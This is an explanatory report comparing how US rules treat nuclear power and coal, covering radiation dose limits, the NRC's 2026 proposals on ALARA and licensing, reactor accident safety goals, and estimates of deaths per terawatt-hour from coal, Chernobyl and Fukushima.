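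The EPA also examined whether the NRC could keep doses this low. It found that the design guides for air releases amount to about 6 millirem in total, because even 15 millirem to the thyroid adds less than half a millirem to the whole-body dose. The NRC writes release limits based on these guides into each plant's licence, inspects radiation protection about twice a year and keeps at least one full-time inspector at every plant. The EPA withdrew its limit for reactors in 1995, and its limit for hospitals, laboratories and other licence holders in 1996, after the NRC had adopted its own 10 millirem level for them (EPA 1996).

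When the EPA withdrew the limit, it said it would consider bringing the limit back if the NRC ever changed its programme in a way that could allow routine releases from reactors to cause doses above 10 millirem.

### Coal plants and their ash

A coal plant needs no radiation licence because its fuel is too weakly radioactive. The NRC's rules exempt any material that contains less than 0.05% uranium or thorium by weight (500 parts per million). Coal is far below that threshold, and so was the fly ash at the Allen plant, although it contained more uranium and thorium by weight than coal does. The exemption depends on concentration, so it applies even to a large plant whose coal contains tonnes of uranium a year.

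The EPA treats coal ash as ordinary solid waste, not as hazardous or radioactive waste. Its 2015 rules require owners of ash ponds and landfills to test the groundwater around them for a list of contaminants and clean it up if the levels are too high. The list includes radium, so the law does limit one kind of radioactivity from coal. A nuclear plant, by contrast, generally has to send even lightly contaminated tools and clothing to a licensed disposal site.

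Waste disposal is probably the clearest case of unequal treatment in the rules for routine radiation. Some nuclear waste that needs a licensed site is no more radioactive than coal ash that a power company may put in a landfill. The difference has a practical reason, since a reactor also contains extremely radioactive material and a simple rule for everything that leaves it is easier to enforce. Such a rule helps prevent mistakes, but it does not mean that the lightly contaminated items are more harmful than the ash.

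### The 2026 proposal

Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, doses below which regulators treat the risk as nil. According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the order called it irrational to make nuclear plants protect people against radiation below natural levels. The order also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity, from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

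The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did only part of what the order suggested. It kept the linear model and rejected determinate limits for cancer, but it would replace ALARA with set dose levels, which it calls a "graded approach". Most of the duties this approach sets for workers' protection already exist. An employer must provide radiation training when a worker's expected dose is above 100 millirem a year, and must monitor each worker's dose above 500. If the projected dose to the public were below 25 millirem, an operator would not have to analyse ways to reduce it. At or above 25, the operator could decline any measure that cost more than $5,200 per person-rem.

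The proposal would also raise the level for radioactive releases from 10 millirem a year to 25, and amend the reactor design guides to match. The operator of a plant above 25 would have to report its releases every year and consider affordable ways to reduce them. If none were worth the cost, the operator could request a higher level, as long as it was under 100. Reactors would still have to meet the EPA's fuel-cycle limit of 25, which the NRC cannot change by itself.

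This part of the proposal is hard to reconcile with the EPA's 1995 promise. The NRC argues that a 25 millirem level still gives an ample margin of safety because the added risk is small compared with the 20% chance that an American will die of cancer anyway. But by the NRC's own figures, the added risk is about 870 in a million, nearly nine times the EPA's benchmark of 100 in a million. The EPA has accepted risks somewhat above that benchmark where few people faced them, but in 1989 it found a risk of 570 in a million unacceptable at the phosphorus plants. If the EPA keeps to its old test, it will have trouble agreeing with the NRC unless it relies on actual doses staying far below the new level.

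The NRC estimates that the new rules would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, spread across every kind of licence holder. Even if all of that went to the country's 95 or so power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. The agency says that existing radiation programmes would comply with the new rules, so no operator would have to change anything. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the main effect to be on companies designing new, smaller reactors, which would know in advance what the NRC requires.

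The NRC published the proposal on 15 July 2026 and expected at the time to finish the rule within months. According to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), more than 550 people joined a public meeting on 10 August, and staff did not have time to answer all their questions. The agency refused requests to extend the comment period past 31 August because a delay would compromise its response to the executive order. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, had already dropped ALARA without asking for public comment.

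### The arguments over ALARA

In announcing its proposal, NRC (2026) concluded that ALARA can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit". ALARA can even do harm. McDermott (2026), in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*, gives an example from Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. A worker who enters an area with slightly radioactive air may have to wear a respirator and full protective clothing, which slow the worker down and can cause heat stress. The heat stress may be more dangerous than the radiation.

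The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, argues in *The Public Confidence Game* that regulators should not hold back nuclear power over a small cancer risk while pollution from fossil fuels kills many thousands of people a year. Out of 10,000 Americans, about 2,000 will die of cancer anyway. The institute calculates that if each of the 10,000 received one millisievert (100 millirem) from a reactor, there would be one more death, and at five millisieverts there would be five more.

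Those numbers need correcting because they are based on a single dose, while the limit applies every year. By the NRC's risk figure, if 10,000 people received one millisievert every year for 70 years, there would be about 35 extra cancer deaths. At five millisieverts a year, there would be about 175. The institute was also writing before the NRC published its proposal, and expected the Energy Department to raise its public limit to five millisieverts. The institute's argument is still strong for real plants, whose neighbours receive around a hundredth of the present limit or less, but it is a much weaker argument for raising the limit. The institute also concedes that looser standards might not noticeably change the cost of new reactors.

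The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised nuclear safety regulation, thinks the NRC's position is inconsistent. Its *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) points out that the agency has reaffirmed the linear model while dropping the principle that follows from it. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, told McDermott that the NRC should improve the principle instead of abolishing it. Katy Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, had expected the agency to clarify what "reasonable" means.

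The NRC replies that a clarification would not last, because inspectors and operators would drift back to reducing every dose they could. It may be right about that, but its phrase "measurable safety benefit" proves less than it seems to, because nobody could measure the benefit of avoiding a few millirem even if the linear model were exactly correct.

The disagreement matters most for workers. Their legal limit is 5,000 millirem a year, while the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2,000. The NRC chose not to adopt the lower figure, partly because American workers' doses were already below it. Higley credits ALARA with keeping average doses well below the legal limit, and suggests the United States may need to match the international figure if it drops ALARA. The industry says it will keep doses low anyway. It has some financial reason to, because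 areas with more radiation need restricted access and extra surveys, which slow the work and raise its cost.

The effect on the public is likely to be small. Existing reactors already have the filters and holding tanks that keep their releases low, and their owners have little to gain by removing them. The effect of new designs is harder to predict, because engineers could leave out equipment that ALARA would have required. Nieh is right that the dose limits are not changing, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because those limits were never what kept doses low.

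### AI's demand for electricity

The rapid construction of data centres for artificial intelligence has added a dispute about why the government is changing the rules now. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' claims of an urgent need for power have put regulators under unprecedented pressure to abandon the linear model and ALARA, with no tested replacement for either. Nuclear plants often take 10 to 20 years to develop, so in their view loosening the rules cannot deliver power on the schedule AI companies want, and the public would face more risk from radiation without a clear benefit.

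They are right that AI is part of the official case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists global competition in energy-intensive technologies "like artificial intelligence" among its reasons for acting urgently. But the NRC kept the linear model, despite the fear that regulators would discard it. Complaints about ALARA also predate the AI boom. In 2015, petitioners asked the commission to drop the principle, and it refused in 2021.

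An urgent need for electricity is a reason to decide quickly, but it doesn't affect whether a few millirem cause cancer. It does affect the benefit of building reactors. The Breakthrough Institute's argument depends on new reactors replacing fossil fuels and so preventing deaths from air pollution. A reactor built to supply a new data centre prevents those deaths only if the data centre would otherwise have run on coal or gas.

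## How safe from accidents must a reactor be, and is anything similar asked of coal?

Under the NRC's safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. These goals date from 1986 and are policy, not law, but reactors must also meet many detailed safety rules that are legally binding. Coal mines, ash ponds and chemical tanks have binding safety rules too, but none of those rules sets a numerical target for the risk that an accident will kill somebody.

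### How the NRC came to put a number on safety

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it. For two decades regulators had no way to calculate how likely a severe accident was, so they chose a set of serious accidents, called design-basis accidents, such as a break in a large cooling pipe. Designers had to show, under pessimistic assumptions, that the plant could withstand each one. Regulators also wanted several layers of protection in case one failed, an approach known as defence in depth. These layers included a strong containment building around the reactor and a site away from large cities.

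Nobody could tell from this how much risk remained. In 1975 the NRC published the first full probabilistic risk assessment of American reactors. In such an assessment, analysts estimate how often each part of a plant fails, work out which combinations of failures would melt the fuel, and estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm. In 1979, part of the fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain how safe it thought a reactor should be.

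The first detailed safety standard proposed for reactors was based on a comparison with coal. According to the NRC's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, it came in 1980 from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel that advises the agency. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly more than a 1,000-megawatt plant can generate in a year. For the same amount of electricity, it proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths, the low end of its estimate for coal, and should aim for fewer than two.

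The commission did not adopt those limits. In 1982 it proposed comparing a reactor's risk with the ordinary death rate instead, and it kept that approach in its final policy.

### The 1986 safety goals

The final policy has two goals in words. One is that a reactor should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. The other compares nuclear power with other ways of generating electricity. To judge whether reactors meet the goals, the commission set two numerical objectives, each equal to 0.1% of a risk that people already face. Danish, Stein and Libus (2024), in *Will Risk Aversion at the NRC Avert the Energy Transition?*, give the death rates that turn these percentages into numbers:

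- About 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. This is the most that reactor accidents should add to the yearly risk of prompt death for an average person living within a mile of the site.
- About 2 in 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, and 0.1% of that is 2 in a million. This is the most that a reactor should add to the yearly risk of fatal cancer for people living within 10 miles.

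Suppose 50,000 people live within 10 miles of a reactor. Cancer kills about 100 of them in an ordinary year. If the reactor only just met the cancer objective, it would cause one more cancer death every ten years. If 1,000 people lived within a mile, the other objective would allow one prompt death every 2,000 years. These are long-run averages. Nearly all years would pass without a serious accident, and one bad year might account for most of the deaths.

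The commission chose 0.1% because it thought people living near a plant would then have "no special concern" about it. This was a judgement about what should worry a plant's neighbours, and the commission added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

Earlier drafts of the objective averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. The commission changed the distance to 10 miles, which made the objective stricter because people farther away generally face less risk, and including them lowers the average.

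Both objectives concern the risk to an individual, so they are the same for a reactor near a city as for one in a desert, although an accident near the city could kill far more people. In 1980 the advisory committee proposed limits on total deaths, with slightly more weight for accidents that kill many people at once, but the final policy made neither idea a numerical objective. The commission also debated including property damage but decided to express the goals only in terms of health. A reactor accident that forced a region to evacuate for decades but gave few people a large dose could therefore be compatible with both objectives, if it were rare enough.

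### Targets for the reactor itself

The number of people an accident would kill is hard to calculate, because it depends on the weather and how quickly people leave as well as on what happens inside the plant. The NRC therefore also uses two simpler targets. The estimated chance that a reactor's fuel will be badly damaged, called the core damage frequency, should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. The chance of a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, should be below 1 in 100,000 a year.

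The two targets are consistent. If a reactor's core is damaged once in 10,000 years on average, and the containment building fails in no more than one in ten of those accidents, a major release happens no more than once in 100,000 years.

In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, also proposed limiting the chance of core damage to 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. It wanted an accident as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have. If each of the 95 or so American power reactors exactly met the target today, there would be about one core damage accident a century among them.

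The 1986 policy also suggested that the chance of a large radioactive release should be below 1 in a million a year. NRC staff spent several years trying to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commission let them stop.

The table sets these numbers beside one that is legally binding, the dose limit for design-basis accidents.

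| Measure | Limit or target | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death from an accident | 5 in 10 million a year | average person within 1 mile | policy objective |
| Death from cancer | 2 in a million a year | population within 10 miles | policy objective |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year | each reactor | working target |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 a year | each reactor | working target |
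| Dose in a design-basis accident | 25 rem in two hours | a person at the plant's boundary | binding regulation |

### What the law requires

An operator does not break the law by missing a safety goal. In 1990 the commission wrote that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and that staff should not impose the working targets as requirements. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a paper from the NRC's chief staff official, confirmed that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation".

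The law still requires adequate protection. The NRC decides case by case whether a plant provides it, and presumes that a plant does if it complies with the agency's regulations. One of these regulations sets the dose limit in the table, 25 rem. That is 25,000 millirem, or about 80 years of natural background radiation, and would add about 1.25 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, according to the NRC's risk figure. The dose is large compared with those from routine releases, but the limit applies to accidents that most plants should never have.

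The goals matter most when the NRC considers new requirements for existing reactors. NRC (1998) reports that the commission wanted staff to use them to define "how safe is safe enough". To require a change that goes beyond adequate protection, the agency must show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. Staff usually start by estimating how much the change would reduce the core damage frequency. A reduction of 1 in 10,000 a year clearly counts as substantial, but a reactor that already meets the target has less risk than that to remove. The goals can therefore protect operators from further demands.

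The commission also noted in 1990 that a sample of plants had done better than the health objectives, which "may or may not" mean its regulations were too strict. Excessive rules might explain the good results, or the calculations might have left out some of the risk. Either way, a goal that reactors already beat costs them little. If accident regulation is too expensive, the expense must come mainly from the detailed rules on design, equipment, testing and staffing.

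### Why the NRC does not compare reactors with coal plants

The second of the 1986 goals is that nuclear power's risks to society should be "comparable to or less than" those of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Reactors would easily pass the comparison with coal, which causes hundreds of times as many deaths per unit of electricity, according to Our World in Data's estimates.

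But the NRC does not make this comparison when it licenses a plant. Danish and colleagues found no step where the agency works out what would generate the electricity if it rejected a reactor, or how many people that alternative would harm.

One reason is that the commission decided its 0.1% objectives would represent both goals, so staff could assess a reactor against the goals without looking at coal. The commission also intended the goals as a guide for judging its regulations in general, not for deciding individual licences.

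The agency's legal role is another reason. Congress created the NRC in 1974 to regulate nuclear power, not to choose among energy sources. The NRC has said it has "only one mission" under that law, which is to make sure the public and the environment are adequately protected if the country uses nuclear energy for civilian purposes. Power companies and state officials usually decide whether to build a reactor or something else. Even if a reactor were far safer than a coal plant, the NRC would still have to decide whether it gave adequate protection.

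The comparison would also require forecasting what would replace a rejected reactor. Danish and colleagues argue that in most of the country it would be a fossil-fuel plant, because wind and solar power are intermittent. That may often be true, but the replacement could be gas, which pollutes much less than coal, or a mixture of sources that changes over the reactor's life.

Environmental reviews are the natural place for such a comparison. Federal agencies must consider alternatives when they study the effects of a major decision, and in 2023 Congress told them to include the environmental harm of not going ahead. However, a separate NRC proposal from July 2026 would exempt more of the agency's decisions, including licence renewals and construction permits, from full reviews, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). This would speed up licensing but give the NRC fewer occasions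 to consider the deaths that a new reactor might prevent.

### The accident rules for coal

Coal mining has killed many workers, and federal law regulates it closely. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year. When methane reaches 1% of the air in a working area, the operator must cut power to electrical equipment there, and at 1.5% most people must leave. The same act covers uranium mines, so mining law does not single out nuclear power for stricter treatment.

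Ash ponds can also fail. In 2008 a dam at a coal plant in Kingston, Tennessee, collapsed and released about 4 million cubic metres of wet ash, which damaged homes but killed nobody that night. The EPA's 2015 rules on coal ash require regular inspections of such ponds and set minimum margins of strength for their dams. If a failure would probably kill people, the pond must handle the largest flood engineers consider possible at the site. If it would do serious damage but probably kill nobody, the pond need only handle a flood expected once in 1,000 years. The 1,000-year standard is a probability, but it covers only one cause of failure. The rules set no limit on the overall chance of a collapse or a death.

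The Clean Air Act covers chemical accidents, such as a release of the ammonia that some coal plants store to remove nitrogen oxides from their smoke. The owner of any facility with more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must prepare a risk management plan and update it every five years. The owner must analyse the worst possible release, review past accidents, set up a prevention programme and coordinate with local emergency services. The EPA does not set a limit on how likely a fatal release may be.

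It makes sense to rely less on probabilities in coal mining, because mining accidents happen often enough for inspectors to learn from them directly, while severe reactor accidents are so rare that somebody has to calculate the risk. But this does not explain the difference between reactors and chemical plants, since a large release of toxic gas is also rare and can also kill people who live nearby. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands.

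### Is the NRC far stricter than the EPA?

Kyle Danish, Paul Libus and Adam Stein make the most detailed case that reactors are held to a stricter standard. Danish and Libus work at the law firm Van Ness Feldman, and Stein directs the nuclear programme at the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute. They compare the NRC's safety goals with the EPA's rules for hazardous air pollutants and conclude that a reactor must pose less risk to the public in its worst conceivable accident than the EPA tolerates from a facility's everyday operation.

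Over a 70-year lifetime, the NRC's cancer objective is slightly looser than the EPA's benchmark. The NRC's objective is 2 in a million per year, which adds up to 140 in a million over 70 years, while the EPA's benchmark is 100 in a million for the whole 70 years. The article mentions that the periods differ but does not convert one into the other, and without that conversion the NRC's objective looks stricter.

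The two numbers differ in other ways too.

| | NRC cancer objective | EPA benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over 70 years | 140 in a million | 100 in a million |
| Outcome counted | deaths from cancer | usually cases of cancer, fatal or not |
| Person considered | average resident within 10 miles | most exposed person |
| Source of the risk | normal operation and accidents | normal operation |
| Force | policy objective | presumption that the EPA can depart from |

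The NRC's objective is looser still because it counts cancer deaths rather than cases. If half of the cancers were fatal, 140 deaths would correspond to 280 cases. The objective is also looser because it averages risk across people within 10 miles, and a reactor's closest neighbour can face a higher risk than that average. Danish and colleagues treat the objective as a limit for the most exposed person, but the 1986 policy applies it to the population of the area.

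The cancer objective is tighter in one respect, because a reactor must fit the risks from accidents and normal operation into the same allowance. The article describes it as covering accidents alone, but the 1986 policy refers to "nuclear power plant operation" in general.

The NRC's objective for prompt deaths is more favourable to their argument. It works out to a risk of 35 in a million over 70 years, about a third of the EPA's benchmark, and NRC staff regard it as the harder of the two objectives for a reactor to meet. The comparison is loose because the EPA's benchmark is for cancer, not sudden death. Even taken at face value, it would make the NRC about three times as strict as the EPA, not dozens of times.

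Danish and colleagues also argue that the NRC's rules are at least ten times stricter than necessary. They cite the EPA's 1995 finding that no reactor site gave its neighbours more than 1 millirem a year, when the EPA would have allowed 10. This compares the doses people actually received with a legal limit. The NRC's design guide for a reactor's gases allows about 5 millirem a year, so the two agencies' rules differed by much less than a factor of ten.

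Their claim that NRC regulations assume a catastrophic accident every year is also misleading. The assumption comes from an optional method in a 2023 draft, which would have let some applicants avoid a full probabilistic risk assessment. Applicants using it would have had to assume a worst-case accident in every year of the plant's life and show that the total dose was still acceptable. The test is very harsh, but they could have chosen the full assessment instead.

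Part of the argument survives these objections. The NRC sets numerical goals for accidents and expects a great deal of analysis, while the EPA requires owners of dangerous chemicals to have a plan and sets no risk limit. The article says that accidents at American chemical facilities have harmed more people than nuclear accidents have worldwide. It gives no figures, and the answer depends on how many later cancers one attributes to Chernobyl. Still, if chemical accidents can be as deadly to a plant's neighbours as reactor accidents, the difference in how the two agencies treat them needs a justification. Danish and colleagues are also right that the NRC leaves out the harm from whatever would replace a rejected reactor. (The EPA does not compare a facility with its alternatives either, but it has no stated goal of doing so.)

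### What changed in 2026

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor, since the existing rules were designed for reactors cooled by ordinary water. The result is known as Part 53. The staff's 2023 draft ran to more than 1,000 pages and had two routes to a licence. One route would have made the 1986 health objectives legal requirements, which Danish and colleagues opposed.

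The final rule took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, 2026). It is optional, and the two older routes remain open (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*). The NRC changed its proposal on the health objectives before finishing the rule (American Nuclear Society, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*). Applicants now propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets (Mondaq, *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings*), and must use a suitable method of risk assessment to show that their design protects the public.

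Part 53 keeps the 25 rem limit for design-basis accidents. For other events, the applicant must demonstrate defence in depth and "an appropriate level of safety", according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). So binding law now gives risk assessment a central place, but the applicant proposes the numerical target. This gives designers more freedom, but they cannot be sure in advance which targets the NRC will accept, and two companies could end up with different ones.

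On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a second, broader set of changes, which would also affect existing reactors and the older licensing routes. Power Magazine counted 17 measures across eight parts of the regulations. One would allow licence renewals of 40 years instead of 20, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. The proposal would also make the rules on where to build a reactor more flexible and let the size of the area that needs an emergency plan depend on the reactor's design. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism" (NRC 2026).

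According to Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs* (2026), the proposal would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event", and NRC staff would have to publish guidance for sorting events between them using "determinate and data-backed criteria". This may be the most important change for accident safety, because a plant generally needs more robust equipment and more cautious calculations for design basis events. If staff moved an unlikely accident into the "beyond design basis" category, a company might save a lot of money without any change to the safety goals or the dose limit. How much risk this would add depends on guidance the NRC has yet to write.

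The proposal was still pending in late October. On 22 October the NRC finished a different rule, which lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations completed under the 2025 executive order (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). In November the agency said it would also narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had drafted the first safety goals. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on significant safety issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. A company building another copy of an approved reactor will probably face less independent review as a result.

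## How many people does each kill, and how much of that do the rules for coal allow?

Coal kills many more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, but the size of the gap depends on which coal plants one counts. Smoke from American coal plants killed about 22 people per terawatt-hour in the early 2000s and about 2 in 2020. The usual figure for nuclear power is 0.03, and a high estimate of the deaths from Chernobyl would raise it to about 0.6. American air pollution rules have prevented many coal deaths, but none limits how many people a plant's smoke may kill.

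### How researchers estimate the deaths

Researchers calculate deaths from coal smoke in steps, starting with what the plants emit. For example, *Quantifying the Efficiency and Equity Implications of Power Plant Air Pollution Control* puts the emissions of 425 American power plants in 1999 at about 11.8 million tons of sulphur dioxide, 5 million tons of nitrogen oxides and 600,000 tons of fine particles. Sulphur dioxide matters most, because the particles that form from it make up most of the PM2.5 that people breathe from coal plants.

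Next, researchers use weather records and a model of the chemistry to work out where the pollution goes and how much of it people breathe. They then need a dose-response curve, which shows how much the death rate rises with each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air. These curves come from studies that follow large groups of people for years. The last step is a multiplication:

extra deaths ≈ ordinary deaths × rise in death rate per microgram × micrograms from coal

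In 2020, coal added an average of 0.07 micrograms per cubic metre to American air, according to *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023). Each microgram raised the death rate of older people by about 1.25%, so coal raised it by about 0.09%. Around 1.75 million people covered by Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65, die in a typical year, and 0.09% of that is about 1,500 deaths. The full calculation, which goes postcode by postcode, gives 1,600. Dividing the number of deaths by the electricity that coal plants generated gives deaths per terawatt-hour.

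The method assumes that even a very small amount of pollution does some harm, as the linear no-threshold model does for radiation. The evidence is stronger for particles, because researchers can see the effect at concentrations that millions of people breathe. Both methods count every death equally, whether the person lost one year of life or fifty.

### Where the usual figures come from

Most comparisons of energy sources trace back to *Electricity generation and health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007), a review in *The Lancet* that drew on European studies of each fuel from extraction to power station. It ranked coal, lignite (a soft, dirty form of coal) and oil as the most harmful, natural gas as much less harmful and nuclear power as less harmful still. It estimated that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. According to Our World in Data, long-term exposure to pollution caused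 between 88% and 99% of the estimated deaths, so mining accidents and sudden smog episodes contribute little.

Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still uses the 2007 figures for fossil fuels. For nuclear power, it makes its own estimate by adding 433 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,314 from Fukushima and dividing by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that the world's reactors generated from 1965 to 2021. The result is 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour. This leaves out deaths from routine releases, which would add only about 0.005, based on UNSCEAR's collective dose for nuclear power and the Oxford estimate of cancer risk.

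The figure of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal is probably too low for the world. It describes European plants, which have good filters, and Our World in Data notes that many plants elsewhere are dirtier and closer to large populations. Research since 2007 has also found air pollution to be deadlier than earlier studies suggested. The 2007 rates imply that fossil-fuel electricity kills about 280,000 people a year, while newer studies imply 1.1 to 2.55 million. If coal's rate rose in the same proportion, it would be 93 to 224. This estimate is rough because it assumes that deaths from coal, oil and gas were equally underestimated, and its upper end depends on a single study with a very high total.

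### American coal plants from 1999 to 2020

Henneman and colleagues made the most direct estimate of coal deaths in the United States. They used sulphur dioxide emissions and daily wind patterns to estimate how much of the pollution in each postcode came from each of 480 coal plants. They then compared this with Medicare records of 32.5 million deaths from 1999 to 2016, and used the results to estimate deaths through 2020. Earlier researchers had instead assumed that particles from coal were as harmful as particles from any other source.

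They found that a microgram of coal particles raised the death rate about 2.1 times as much as a microgram of fine particles in general. They attributed 460,000 deaths over the 22 years to coal particles. About 390,000 of these occurred between 1999 and 2007, or more than 43,000 a year. By 2020 the annual number had fallen to 1,600.

American coal plants generated roughly 1,960 terawatt-hours a year in the early period and about 770 in 2020. Deaths per terawatt-hour fell from about 22, close to the European figure, to about 2, so the drop in generation explains only part of the fall in total deaths. By 2020, companies had closed many plants and fitted others with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. At the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania, attributable deaths fell from about 640 a year to 80 after the owners installed scrubbers in 2009 and 2010.

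Henneman and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could account for their whole result if it were associated with both coal pollution and death rates by a ratio of about 1.125. That is a fairly weak association, so such a factor is easy to imagine. But the team also looked at changes over time within each postcode, which removes any lasting differences between places, and found that death rates fell most where coal pollution fell most. It is hard to think of a hidden factor that would also produce that pattern.

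The claim that coal particles are unusually deadly is less certain, because some studies have found little sign of it. If coal particles are only as harmful as other particles, the total falls to between 200,000 and 240,000 deaths, and the early rate to about 10 or 12 per terawatt-hour. Other choices raise the total, which reached 790,000 when the team adjusted its pollution estimates to match rural monitor readings.

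The 2020 figure is more likely to be too low than too high. The same comparison with monitors suggested that the main model overestimated how fast coal pollution fell. The study also counted only people in Medicare and left out mining accidents and climate change. So 2 deaths per terawatt-hour is probably a low estimate for a country with good pollution controls, while 25 or more is realistic for plants without them.

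### Estimates for Chernobyl

Estimates of deaths from Chernobyl range from fewer than 100 to 60,000. Most of the disagreement is about whether to count cancers that small doses of radiation may have caused among very many people.

The lowest figure includes only deaths that doctors can connect to the accident with some confidence. Two workers died in the explosion and 28 from radiation sickness soon afterwards. Another 19 people who had survived radiation sickness had died by 2006, though many of them from unrelated causes, such as tuberculosis and injury. Fifteen people who drank milk contaminated with radioactive iodine as children had died of thyroid cancer by 2005.

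Thyroid cancer will cause more deaths over time. Doctors recorded 19,233 cases between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident and lived in the affected areas. UNSCEAR attributes only about a quarter of these to radiation, because doctors screening far more children also found cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Between 2% and 8% of patients with this cancer eventually die of it, which implies 96 to 385 deaths among the cases attributed to radiation. Our World in Data takes the high end and adds the 30 early deaths and all 19 later ones, for a total of 433.

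The higher estimates come from applying the linear no-threshold model to the wider population. In 2005 the World Health Organization estimated that up to 4,000 people, mainly those most heavily exposed, could die. Other reports from about that time, which counted people across Europe and beyond, estimated 16,000 to 60,000 deaths.

Our World in Data considers these figures too high. UNSCEAR found no persuasive evidence of other health effects in the general population, and cancer rates in Ukraine were no higher near the plant than farther away. Our World in Data takes this as a sign that radiation below some level is harmless, but the inference is weak because even 16,000 extra deaths would be too few to notice among the roughly 100 million Europeans of that generation who will die of cancer anyway. The evidence is compatible with both no extra deaths in the general population and many thousands.

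Estimates of deaths from coal consist almost entirely of statistical deaths, which researchers calculate by multiplying a tiny extra risk by a huge population. The figure of 433 deaths for Chernobyl leaves out deaths of this kind. Anyone who accepts the coal estimates should therefore compare them with one of the higher Chernobyl estimates, or explain why small doses of particle pollution kill people when small doses of radiation don't.

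### Estimates for Fukushima

In 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and the evacuation that followed has killed far more people than the radiation has. The Japanese government attributes one death to radiation, that of a worker who developed lung cancer, and 2,313 deaths to the evacuation, up from 573 in the year after the accident. More than 160,000 people left the area, and many spent months in crowded gyms and schools. Stress, lost places in care homes and disrupted hospitals all contributed to the deaths.

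This figure is uncertain because the region was also recovering from the earthquake and tsunami, and officials could not fully separate the effects of those disasters from the effects of the evacuation. Nobody knows how many people radiation would have killed if everyone had stayed. Some critics think the evacuation was much larger than it needed to be. If they are right, part of the toll resulted from a mistaken response to the accident.

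It still seems right to count these deaths against nuclear power, because there would have been no evacuation without the accident. They make up 84% of the deaths in Our World in Data's nuclear estimate. Excluding them would lower the rate from 0.03 to about 0.004 deaths per terawatt-hour.

### Does coal remain more dangerous on every estimate?

The table lists the estimates in order. The nuclear rows are based on the world's nuclear output from 1965 to 2021, and all but the last of them include 2,314 deaths from Fukushima.

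| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal, world, scaled up for newer research | 93 to 224 |
| Coal, Europe, 2007 estimate | 25 |
| Coal, United States, 1999 to 2007 | 22 |
| Gas, Europe, 2007 estimate | 3 |
| Coal, United States, 2020 | 2 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Nuclear, with 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl | 0.64 |
| Nuclear, with 16,000 | 0.19 |
| Nuclear, with 4,000 | 0.07 |
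| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear, with 433 | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, with 433 and no evacuation deaths | 0.004 |

Coal is more dangerous than nuclear power on all of these estimates. Even if 60,000 people die because of Chernobyl, coal at the European rate is nearly 40 times as deadly. The gap is much narrower for American coal plants in 2020, which come out only about three times as deadly as nuclear power on that assumption, or about 70 times on Our World in Data's. (American coal appears below gas in the table only because the two figures come from different methods.)

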